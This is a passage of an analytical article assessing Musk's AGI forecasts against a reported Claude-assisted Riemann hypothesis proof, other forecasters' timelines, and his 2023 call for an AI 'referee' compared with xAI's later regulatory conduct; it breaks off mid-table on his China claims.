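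The comparison still has some merit. A large model is trained on more text than any person could read, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once, so it may be more like a profession than a person. If so, Musk's definition of AGI is much more demanding than the launch coverage's description of AI "that can solve problems like a human", and 2029 was a bolder forecast than most readers would have realised.

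The opposite difficulty is that a narrow system might meet the definition. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists had tried to do for decades. In a letter that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, quoted in 2024, the Berkeley professor Jennifer Listgarten called this "a fantastic feat" that had greatly advanced a very important problem. If predicting protein structure is a fundamental question, AI had substantially solved one before Musk spoke. But AlphaFold can't write a letter or plan a holiday, and hardly anyone would call it AGI.

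Listgarten also credited the DeepMind researchers, who built the program for this one purpose. Musk said the computer must solve the question, but he didn't explain how much people could help.

He also didn't say what makes a question fundamental. Some of his examples, such as dark energy and the nature of gravity, came from physics, but the one he asked a computer to solve ("Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution?") came from pure mathematics.

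### The proof of November 2026

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 about the zeta function, a formula that takes in complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) and is closely connected to the primes. He conjectured that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is exactly one half. If he was right, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

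On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to handle. Stepanov's technique came from calculus and fails for the whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, he replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude calculated how many the argument required.

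He credited Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". He also warned that his description of Claude's parts of the argument, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The release contained about 175,000 files, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A successful check shows that the argument proves the statement written in the code, provided the code adds no extra assumptions. It doesn't show that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, because an author could accidentally or deliberately misstate the problem and prove something easier.

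Mathematicians already had a trustworthy statement of the Riemann hypothesis to compare with Alpöge's theorem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal version in Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean users build together, more than a year before there was any proof to check against it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version.

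A day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof as correct. They had "full confidence" in the proof, which they put at 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the details. Volunteers ran the proof through Lean's own checker and several others written in different languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The volunteers used an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

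Both organisations would like people to trust Lean, but they have no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. The proof could be wrong only if several independent programs shared an error, or if the experts misread a statement that number theorists can read for themselves. This is very strong evidence, but only for the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version, on which a large part of number theory depends.

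James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said he was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He noted that no human fully understands the proof yet. Alpöge says he intends to study the argument and write it up properly.

Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*, a Polish report based partly on the BBC's, says that two researchers released a rival 940-page proof at around the same time, after twelve years of work by traditional methods. If their proof is also correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI in 2026. That would make Claude's achievement less superhuman, but the computer would still have solved the problem.

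The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged Alpöge's announcement, and in early December the institute was still deciding whether he could have the million-dollar prize. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," said Martin Bridson, the institute's president. The rules require a two-year wait after publication, so even if a journal published the proof immediately, the institute couldn't pay before late 2028, by which time Musk's range for AGI will have begun.

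### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI had made the year's other famous claim in September, when it announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's version includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The Clay institute's official description of the problem allows such a force in a proof that flows can break down, so including one doesn't necessarily avoid the original problem.

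Researchers have less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an Israeli newspaper report that relays the BBC's coverage of 2 December. Critics also argued that the company had relied on earlier work more than it admitted. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted their own results about the breakdown of fluid equations on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

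In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes claim, along with a post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) described some of the contents. Many of the papers come with Lean proofs, which outsiders can run. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. No outside organisation seems to have vouched for the whole collection as the Lean groups vouched for Alpöge's proof, and doing so would be a huge job.

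One of the manuscripts was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. It gave a new zero-free region, an area of the complex plane where the zeta function can't equal zero. The hypothesis implies the largest such region possible, so Alpöge's proof superseded this result about six weeks later.

### Whether a machine has met the threshold

Musk asked for a computer's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude, not an xAI model, has now produced one. On 10 November, ten days before the solution was announced, Musk told a user on X that his own unreleased model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

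The main reservation is that Alpöge chose the approach and found the substitute for Stepanov's technique, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found either without him. If Musk meant that a computer had to solve the question alone, his test may not have been met. But human scientists also build on other people's ideas, and Musk never said that an AI had to work alone, so on an ordinary reading of his words, a machine has passed his test.

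His theory of how AGI would come also looks better in this light. At the launch he predicted that AI would have to generate its own material and then judge it, and he compared two of DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from human games and beat a champion four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Musk called AlphaZero, learned only by playing itself and beat that version of AlphaGo a hundred games to nil. Mathematics suits this method because software can check a model's proofs, whereas there is no comparable check on whether a novel is good.

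Musk went much further than his own definition required. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he called the proof a feat of superintelligence on 21 November, and the next day wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. "Welcome to the singularity," he added. (El Cronista has "unequivocal" in its headline and "undeniable" in its text, probably because it translated the post more than once.)

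Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and longtime sceptic of language models, replied that we apparently have superintelligence but still don't have fully self-driving cars, even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also said that robots can't do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

By the standard Musk set in 2023, LeCun is right. Musk said a superintelligence would be smarter than any human at anything, and a single proof, however great, is evidence only of ability in mathematics. Alpöge's own account suggests that a human still contributed something useful even to that proof. Bridson was more careful in the BBC interview that Globes relays. He said people should no longer underestimate AI systems' raw intellectual ability compared with humans', and he expected scientific breakthroughs that had seemed decades away to come much sooner.

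If Musk was right in November 2026, his 2023 forecasts were too late, because AGI would have arrived more than a year before the start of his range. The Wednesday forecast would still be correct as Fox Business reported it, that he would be surprised if superintelligence hadn't come by 2029, but the "five or six years away" version would be wrong.

### Musk's other dates

The forecast of AGI around 2029 can't be scored yet, because its range runs to the end of 2030 and Musk named no judge and no test beyond the fundamental question. His other forecasts give some idea of how much weight to put on it. The table draws on The Decoder for 2020 and on Marcus's *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* for 2022. The April 2024 forecasts come from Musk's interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans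 by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported the interview, and Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* quoted it at length. For 2026, the table uses Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей*, a Russian report on Musk's interview with The Economist, along with *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) and *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026).

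| When Musk spoke | What he expected | Date he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | As early as 2025 |
| Late May 2022 | AGI | By 2029 |
| 12 July 2023 | Digital superintelligence | About mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| 14 July 2023 | AGI | 2028 to 2030 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | More "sentient compute" in AI than in all humans | About 2029 |
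| July 2026 | AI better than people at any task | By about mid-2031 |
| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI ahead of people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |
| 22 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Already here |

Musk's April 2024 forecast for the end of 2025 failed. He effectively admitted this in August 2026, when he said superhuman ability at digital work alone was more than a year away. As Marcus observed, Musk had quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. The 2020 forecast is harder to fault, because "as early as" only means that something is possible.

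Musk's predictions from the summer of 2026 are especially confusing. Between July and September, his date for AI surpassing people at everything moved from about 2031 to 2028 at the latest. Some of the difference may come from the reporting. Kommersant says that in July he was talking about any task, but *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a viewer's summary of the same interview, says he meant the sum of human intelligence, which Musk has always treated as harder to surpass. If the viewer was right, his date for AI surpassing that sum slipped from about 2029 to about 2031 between the two interviews.

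A forecaster who has named 2025, 2027, 2029 and 2031 will probably be close with one of them. If AGI arrives in 2029, Musk will deserve some credit for predicting it in 2022 and 2023, but less than someone who had kept to that date. Marcus also points to Musk's record with self-driving cars. In 2015 Musk said they were two years away, and he said much the same every year until Marcus wrote in 2022.

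### Marcus's bets

Several people have tried to turn Musk's forecasts into claims specific enough for a judge to settle. When Musk gave the 2029 date in May 2022, Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet with five specific conditions, as he explained in Fortune (Marcus, 2022). Other people added money, starting with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, and within a week the offer had reached $500,000. Musk didn't reply.

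Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things:

- watch a film and say accurately who the characters are and what they want
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

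Musk would have won if AI could do at least three of the tasks, and in 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three. The list tests generality much better than Musk's own definition, since a narrow prover could do only the last task. Claude's Lean proof suggests that AI may manage that task well before 2029, though Claude formalised its own argument and the task requires formalising anyone's. The cooking task depends on robots, and LeCun's complaint about an eight-year-old's abilities applies to it.

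In April 2024 Marcus offered Musk $1 million that AI wouldn't be smarter than the smartest individuals by the end of 2025, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. They would have won by finding one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Marcus's proposed examples included writing Pulitzer-quality books, making Nobel-quality discoveries and riding a mountain bike through a forest. The mountain bike is unfair, since Musk had said "smarter", but the other two are fair. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's representatives about the bet and got no answer. Marcus made another million-dollar offer over the August 2026 forecast and got no reply to that either.

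Musk's silence is weak evidence about his beliefs. Someone with his money who thought he was right might be expected to accept the offers, but Musk may never have seen them, or may not have wanted to give a critic the publicity.

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks, none of which needs a robot. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges decides, and both men agree that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

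This bet is also a good test of Musk's August 2026 forecast, which has the same deadline and likewise leaves out physical work. Musk's claim is stronger, because AI that is superhuman at everything digital should manage all ten tasks, so if Brundage loses, Musk will have been wrong too. One of the tasks is to make a paradigm-shifting discovery with little or no human involvement. The judges might consider Alpöge's proof important enough, but they would have to decide how much of it he had done himself.

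### What other forecasters expect

Other forecasts made in 2026 put AGI anywhere from 2028 to 2050, partly because they define it differently. On 26 July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, put "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Musk's date of 2029 falls between the two. About 1,800 people had contributed to the first forecast and 1,900 to the second. The second question has stricter conditions, including assembling a complicated model car, which probably account for much of the four-year gap.

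*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates for AGI, which it defined as AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050, and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 2047.

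This definition is so broad that one occupation in which AI stays slightly behind could delay the date for years. A mathematician who applies Musk's fundamental-question test might say AGI has arrived, while the institute's panel would still be waiting for it to outdo a very good lawyer, architect and accountant. But the definition alone doesn't explain a gap of nearly twenty years. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

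The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development, expects faster progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. It estimated a length of at least 16 hours for a model it tested in March 2026. If that length kept doubling every 4.25 months, it would pass 3,000 hours by the end of 2028, which is more than a year and a half of a person's working time.

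That calculation would put something like AGI inside Musk's range, but it could be wrong in several ways. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, the tasks are mostly in software, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't as dependable as a good employee. The Metaculus list and the institute's survey from April and May also predate Alpöge's proof, so neither shows how much forecasters have changed their minds since November.

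## Regulation with a "referee" that does not slow AGI much

Musk gave his 2029 date in response to a question about regulation. The team member who asked it summed up Musk's view as wanting rules that didn't slow progress too much. Musk agreed, then described how a regulator should work and how much delay to AGI he would accept.

### What Musk proposed

At the launch Space, Musk argued that even a game has referees, so AI companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what they do. On Wednesday, according to NTD, he had said that without regulation companies might take "dangerous" short cuts. He told a listener on Friday that oversight wasn't perfect but was "better than nothing".

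On both evenings he also mentioned an industry group like the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios. He thought one would be useful for AI, but said on Friday that there had to be regulation too. The film comparison helps to explain why an industry group might not be enough. The association has run America's age ratings since 1968, and they work fairly well because most cinemas enforce them. An AI developer can put a model online directly, without an intermediary that could enforce a rating.

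According to the transcript on Readwise, the regulator would first study the technology until it was broadly understood, and only then propose rules. If "all or most parties" agreed to a proposal, it would take effect, and companies would get some time to comply. On Wednesday, NBC San Diego reported, Musk had said he wanted policymakers to spend a few years learning before they moved to "oversight, with consultation with industry".

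These steps don't fit well with his forecasts. A few years from July 2023 is around the middle of 2026. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal in April 2021 into a law in force in August 2024, and then gave companies more time to comply. An American regulator that began drafting in mid-2026 and worked at the same speed would have its first rules in late 2029, in the middle of Musk's range for AGI and after the date by which he expected digital superintelligence.

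Musk also said the regulator could be "political or private". A private regulator might be hard to tell apart from the industry group he thought wasn't enough, and he didn't explain what would make it independent of the companies.

### Why having to explain yourself might help

Musk said oversight of cars and rockets works more because Tesla and SpaceX have to think a problem through internally and then justify their answer than because regulators tell them what to do. The extra thinking, he said, makes the product safer.

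SpaceX's record gives this some support. The first full test flight of Starship, its largest rocket, ended in an explosion in April 2023 and wrecked the launch pad. SpaceX ran the investigation, supervised by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which closed it that September with a list of 63 corrective actions. SpaceX's engineers knew the rocket far better than the agency did, so they probably worked out most of the fixes. The second flight, in November, got further and left the pad intact. The example isn't conclusive, since SpaceX wanted the rocket to work and would have made many of the changes anyway.

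Boeing also had to justify the 737 MAX to the FAA. It later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. So having to explain a product to a regulator doesn't guarantee that a company thinks harder about it. The requirement helps when the regulator knows enough to spot a bad explanation and can reject it. This is a good argument for Musk's first step, in which the regulator learns before it acts, but he said nothing about a power to reject explanations.

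His two examples differ on that point. SpaceX needs an FAA licence before it launches. Tesla certifies its own cars against federal standards, and the road safety agency mostly acts later, by investigating defects and pressing for recalls. An AI developer would need approval before releasing a model under the first system, but under the second, regulators would mostly step in after the release. Musk didn't say which he wanted, but he said a digital superintelligence "could end up being in charge", and if that happened it would be too late to recall it.

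### Who has to agree

Much of Musk's proposal depends on the phrase "all or most parties", which is probably what he said, because the forum summary *Elon Musk Announces xAI* has the same words. If he meant all, any one party could block any rule. If he meant most, the result would depend on who counts as a party, and he didn't name any.

Six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House in 2026. If only those six had a vote, three of them could block a rule. If universities, trade unions and consumer groups also had votes, the companies could be outvoted every time, and Musk would presumably not have called that consultation with industry.

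American law already has a similar procedure. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, a federal agency can bring together representatives of the people a rule would affect and ask them to agree on a draft, normally unanimously. If they fail, the agency can write the rule itself, so companies have a reason to settle. Musk didn't say what should happen when the parties disagree. Without a similar fallback, companies could delay a rule they dislike by refusing to agree.

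Asking companies to agree to a rule can still be useful. A developer might want to test its models for an extra month but fear that a rival would use the month to get ahead. A rule that binds everyone removes this fear, so companies can sincerely agree to a rule that none of them would follow alone. This works best when the rule burdens them all about equally. A company that is behind has much less reason to accept a rule that would keep it there, and xAI was far behind in July 2023.

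In September 2023 Musk joined other technology leaders at a closed Senate meeting on AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a new federal agency that would license certain kinds of AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said afterwards that participants had suggested various ways to regulate AI but that "no consensus emerged yet", according to Roll Call (2023). Under Musk's procedure, that lack of agreement would have stopped the licensing proposal.

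### Six to twelve months

Musk said that regulation should not meaningfully slow the arrival of AGI. If AGI took another six or twelve months, that was "really not a big deal", and a year spent making sure it was safe would probably be worthwhile. He seems to have ruled out a full halt for a very long time, although the word "halt" is garbled in the transcript. He and others had called for a six-month pause in the open letter of March 2023.

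Musk may have meant the year as a limit on how long a regulator should take, or he may only have been guessing how long safety would take. His next remark, that he wouldn't expect a substantial slowdown, suggests he was guessing. He didn't make clear whether the regulator should hold AGI back if safety takes five years instead.

A rough calculation shows that twelve months isn't a special threshold. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AGI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favorable to speed. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. A five-year delay would be worth it for a cut of about four points. Musk told the congressmen that the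 chance of a bad outcome was "not 0%" but gave no figure, so he can't have arrived at a year this way.

The calculation leaves out the main argument against a long delay, that a more careless developer might build AGI first. Musk relied on this argument when he called a pause unrealistic. Opponents of regulation usually make the same point about China, but Musk told both audiences that he expected China to regulate too.

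Nobody could check afterwards whether regulation had kept within Musk's limit of a six-to-twelve-month delay, because his forecast for AGI, 2029 give or take a year, has a margin at least as large. If AGI arrived in 2030, the reason could be either regulation or an error in his forecast.

### Khanna's agency and Gallagher's doubt

The two congressmen disagreed about whether a regulator could oversee AI effectively. Before the event, The Hill's *Gallagher, Khanna to talk AI with Musk* described both as wanting to balance the benefits of AI against its dangers. According to NTD, Khanna thought Congress knew too little about advanced AI, so he wanted an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a panel of experts, to oversee it.

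An agency like the FDA would be a much tougher referee than the one Musk described. A drug company has to prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the FDA can refuse even if most drug companies disagree. It aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months and on a priority one in about six. Musk's six to twelve months referred to a single delay on the way to AGI, while the FDA reviews each drug, after years of trials. AI companies now release major models every few months, so under a ten-month review they would have several models waiting at once.

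Gallagher didn't think such an agency could keep up. He said that a sensible AI law passed that year "might be outdated very quickly", and he wanted a more dynamic way of regulating that didn't stifle innovation. He called this the core dilemma. His example is an argument against Congress writing technical details into a law. It partly supports Khanna, since an agency can change its rules without a new vote. But agencies are slow too, and a major federal rule often takes years.

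A good example of Gallagher's point came soon after. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Within a year OpenAI had released o1, a model that got much of its ability from working longer on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, a risk Gallagher hadn't mentioned.

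Two years after the conversation, the agency Khanna proposed still did not exist. He complained in September 2025 that "we have no regulation" and that technology companies had carte blanche, according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). The closest measure to his proposal came in June 2026, when Trump signed an order under which developers can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, according to Citizen Digital's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), whereas drug companies must go through the FDA.

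### SB 1047

Musk kept asking for a referee after the launch. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, he said that regulation "will be annoying" but that having a referee was a good thing (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). He and xAI have since had several chances to accept one. The table lists what they did in each case and who would have judged the company.

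| Date | Act | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Musk backs California's SB 1047 | Outside auditors and the state attorney general |
| July 2025 | xAI agrees to sign one chapter of the EU code of practice | The European Commission |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its safety framework | xAI |
| December 2025 and April 2026 | xAI sues California and Colorado over AI laws | The two states, if the laws survive |
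| May 2026 | xAI agrees to government testing of its models | A federal testing centre that can't block a release |
| September 2026 | Musk supports a call to slow down | Nobody |
| September 2026 | xAI signs the White House accord | An auditor that the company hires |

SB 1047 is the clearest case of Musk acting on his launch position. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

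On 26 August 2024 Musk wrote on X that it was a "tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years, and that the state should regulate AI as it does any technology that could endanger the public. The bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time, so sceptics could question his motives. But it would clearly have applied to xAI's next models too, since xAI was building a very large computing cluster in Memphis.

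OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Because most of the big developers didn't agree to it, the bill would have failed under the procedure Musk proposed in 2023. By supporting it, he backed stricter regulation than he had proposed then. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them for risky purposes.

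Musk had more influence over government in early 2025 than any other AI executive because he worked in the White House as head of Trump's cost-cutting project. If he pressed for an AI regulator then, it had no visible effect on policy.

### xAI's own safety framework

xAI had meanwhile promised to regulate itself. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it was one of 16 companies that undertook to publish a safety framework, a document explaining which risks from a model they would consider intolerable and how they would prevent them. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, which covered only future models, and said that it would finish a revised version within three months. It published the finished Risk Management Framework in August, about three months late. By then it had already released Grok 4, without the safety report that other leading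 developers usually publish alongside a new model.

In the framework, xAI said it would release a model if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. That is a very low standard for a company that had promised an AI that says what it believes. Outsiders can at least check the result, because much of the test is public.

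Independent groups have given xAI low marks for safety. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 letter, gave it a D-minus in December 2024 and a D in both July and December 2025, when no company did better than a C-plus. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored xAI's risk management at 18% in July 2025, compared with 35% for Anthropic, which came first. Both groups rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that does careful safety work without publishing it will get a bad grade. That seems unlikely to explain xAI's results, since former employees have described safety there as neglected.

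The episode is a small test of Musk's theory that having to justify yourself makes you think. xAI had promised governments and other companies a framework, but nobody could penalise it for delivering it late or setting an easy limit, and it did both. This supports his 2023 claim that companies shouldn't be left to decide alone.

### Europe and the state laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they are obeying the AI Act. At the end of July, xAI announced on X that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules went too far. xAI still has to obey the law on transparency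 and copyright, but must find its own way to prove that it does.

This is close to what Musk asked for. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting nearly a thousand companies, academics and other interested people. xAI accepted the one chapter that applies only to the most capable models, which covers the dangers that had led Musk to call for a referee. Meta refused to sign any of the code. But xAI hasn't fully accepted a referee, because it left out the copyright chapter, which would probably have caused it the most trouble since it had trained Grok on public posts and web pages.

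xAI's lawsuits are harder to reconcile with the launch position. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. It argued that the summary would give away trade secrets and that the state was forcing it to speak. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. That April xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its main argument was again free speech, because it believed the law would make it shape Grok's answers to fit the state's views about fairness.

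Neither law is about the dangers that Musk discussed in 2023. He wanted a referee because a superintelligence might harm humanity, which is consistent with objecting to publishing a list of datasets. The Colorado argument follows from another launch claim, his warning against training an AI to be politically correct. A company that challenges a law in court is also working within the rules.

The California suit is harder to reconcile with what Musk said about cars and rockets, though. He thought companies benefit from having to justify themselves, and explaining where training data came from is a simple example of that. xAI could answer that he meant explaining things to a regulator in private, as SpaceX does with the FAA, but then it could have asked California to let it file the summary confidentially.

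### Government testing

In May 2026 xAI came closer to having a referee. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to let a centre in the US Commerce Department evaluate their models before and after public release. Companies may give the centre versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that its staff can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), the centre looks at risks such as cyberattacks and misuse.

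This resembles the first step in Musk's proposal, where the regulator gains insight before it writes rules. It also makes xAI answer to people who understand the technology. But the centre has no power over what happens next. If it found that a new version of Grok could help someone break into a power station, xAI would decide whether to release it.

### The call to slow down and the White House accord

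In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow development of the most advanced AI systems for safety. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. The Russian state owns Sputnik, but the Indian news agency ANI had reported the endorsements that September, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

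Musk's support fits his 2023 statement that a little slowing would be worthwhile. It may go further, since Amodei wanted developers to coordinate their pace. But the post gave no reasons and did not commit xAI to anything. In November he was still talking about the next version of Grok and comparing it with Anthropic's models.

On 29 September, two years after Newsom's veto, Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for xAI. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia also signed, along with OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. The companies will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and an independent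 committee of the board will receive all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. That is almost the opposite of Musk's remark that it shouldn't be just up to companies to decide. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The regular meetings look like the part of Musk's plan that he thought useful but insufficient, an industry group like the film industry's.

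Each company chooses and pays its own outside auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, though a defender could argue that this auditor is the private regulator Musk allowed for. Congress decided in 2002 that financial auditors needed a supervisor, after the energy company Enron collapsed even though a respected auditor had approved its books. The accord has no such supervisor for AI auditors. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, and would have let the attorney general sue companies that skipped them.

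Musk may see the accord as a beginning. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, in The Western Journal, quotes passages in which the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Musk recommended roughly this order in 2023, with agreed standards first and laws later. He didn't explain his signature that way, though. His post from the same day, which the article reproduces, contains the words "Super Intelligence" and a link.

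The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House listed SpaceX among the meeting's participants, whereas the accord had named xAI. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* explains that SpaceX had by then folded xAI into its own AI unit. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date.

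These are much easier to check than anything Musk said about a referee in 2023, since SpaceX will either have hired an auditor by New Year or not. It is less clear what the public will learn from the audit. Under the accord, the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, and Musk has enough votes to elect most of SpaceX's board.

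## What Musk said he told Chinese officials, and what he concluded

At the launch Space, Musk said the biggest counterargument he heard to regulating AI was that the West would regulate and China would not, letting China leap ahead. He replied that he had recently been in China, had stressed to its leaders the importance of regulating AI, and believed they would do it.

### The visit and the four claims

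Musk went to China at the end of May 2023 as chief executive of Tesla, which makes cars in Shanghai. He met Qin Gang, then the foreign minister, on 30 May, and the ministers of commerce and industry the next day. According to Reuters reporters Singh and Tong, he also met Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who dealt with science and technology and sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-man body at the top of the Communist Party. Ding is the person Musk most likely meant by "senior leadership".

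Musk first described his talks with Chinese officials on 5 June, in a Twitter Spaces conversation with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was then running for president. He said the talks were productive and had covered the risks of AI, and that he understood China would begin to regulate it. He said more in July. *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*, by Butts in the South China Morning Post, covers the Wednesday conversation and is the source of the quotations in the middle column below. Musk made four separate claims.

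| What Musk claimed | Congressional Space, 12 July | Launch Space, 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| He urged Chinese leaders to regulate AI | They were "in strong agreement" on oversight | He "took pains to emphasize" it |
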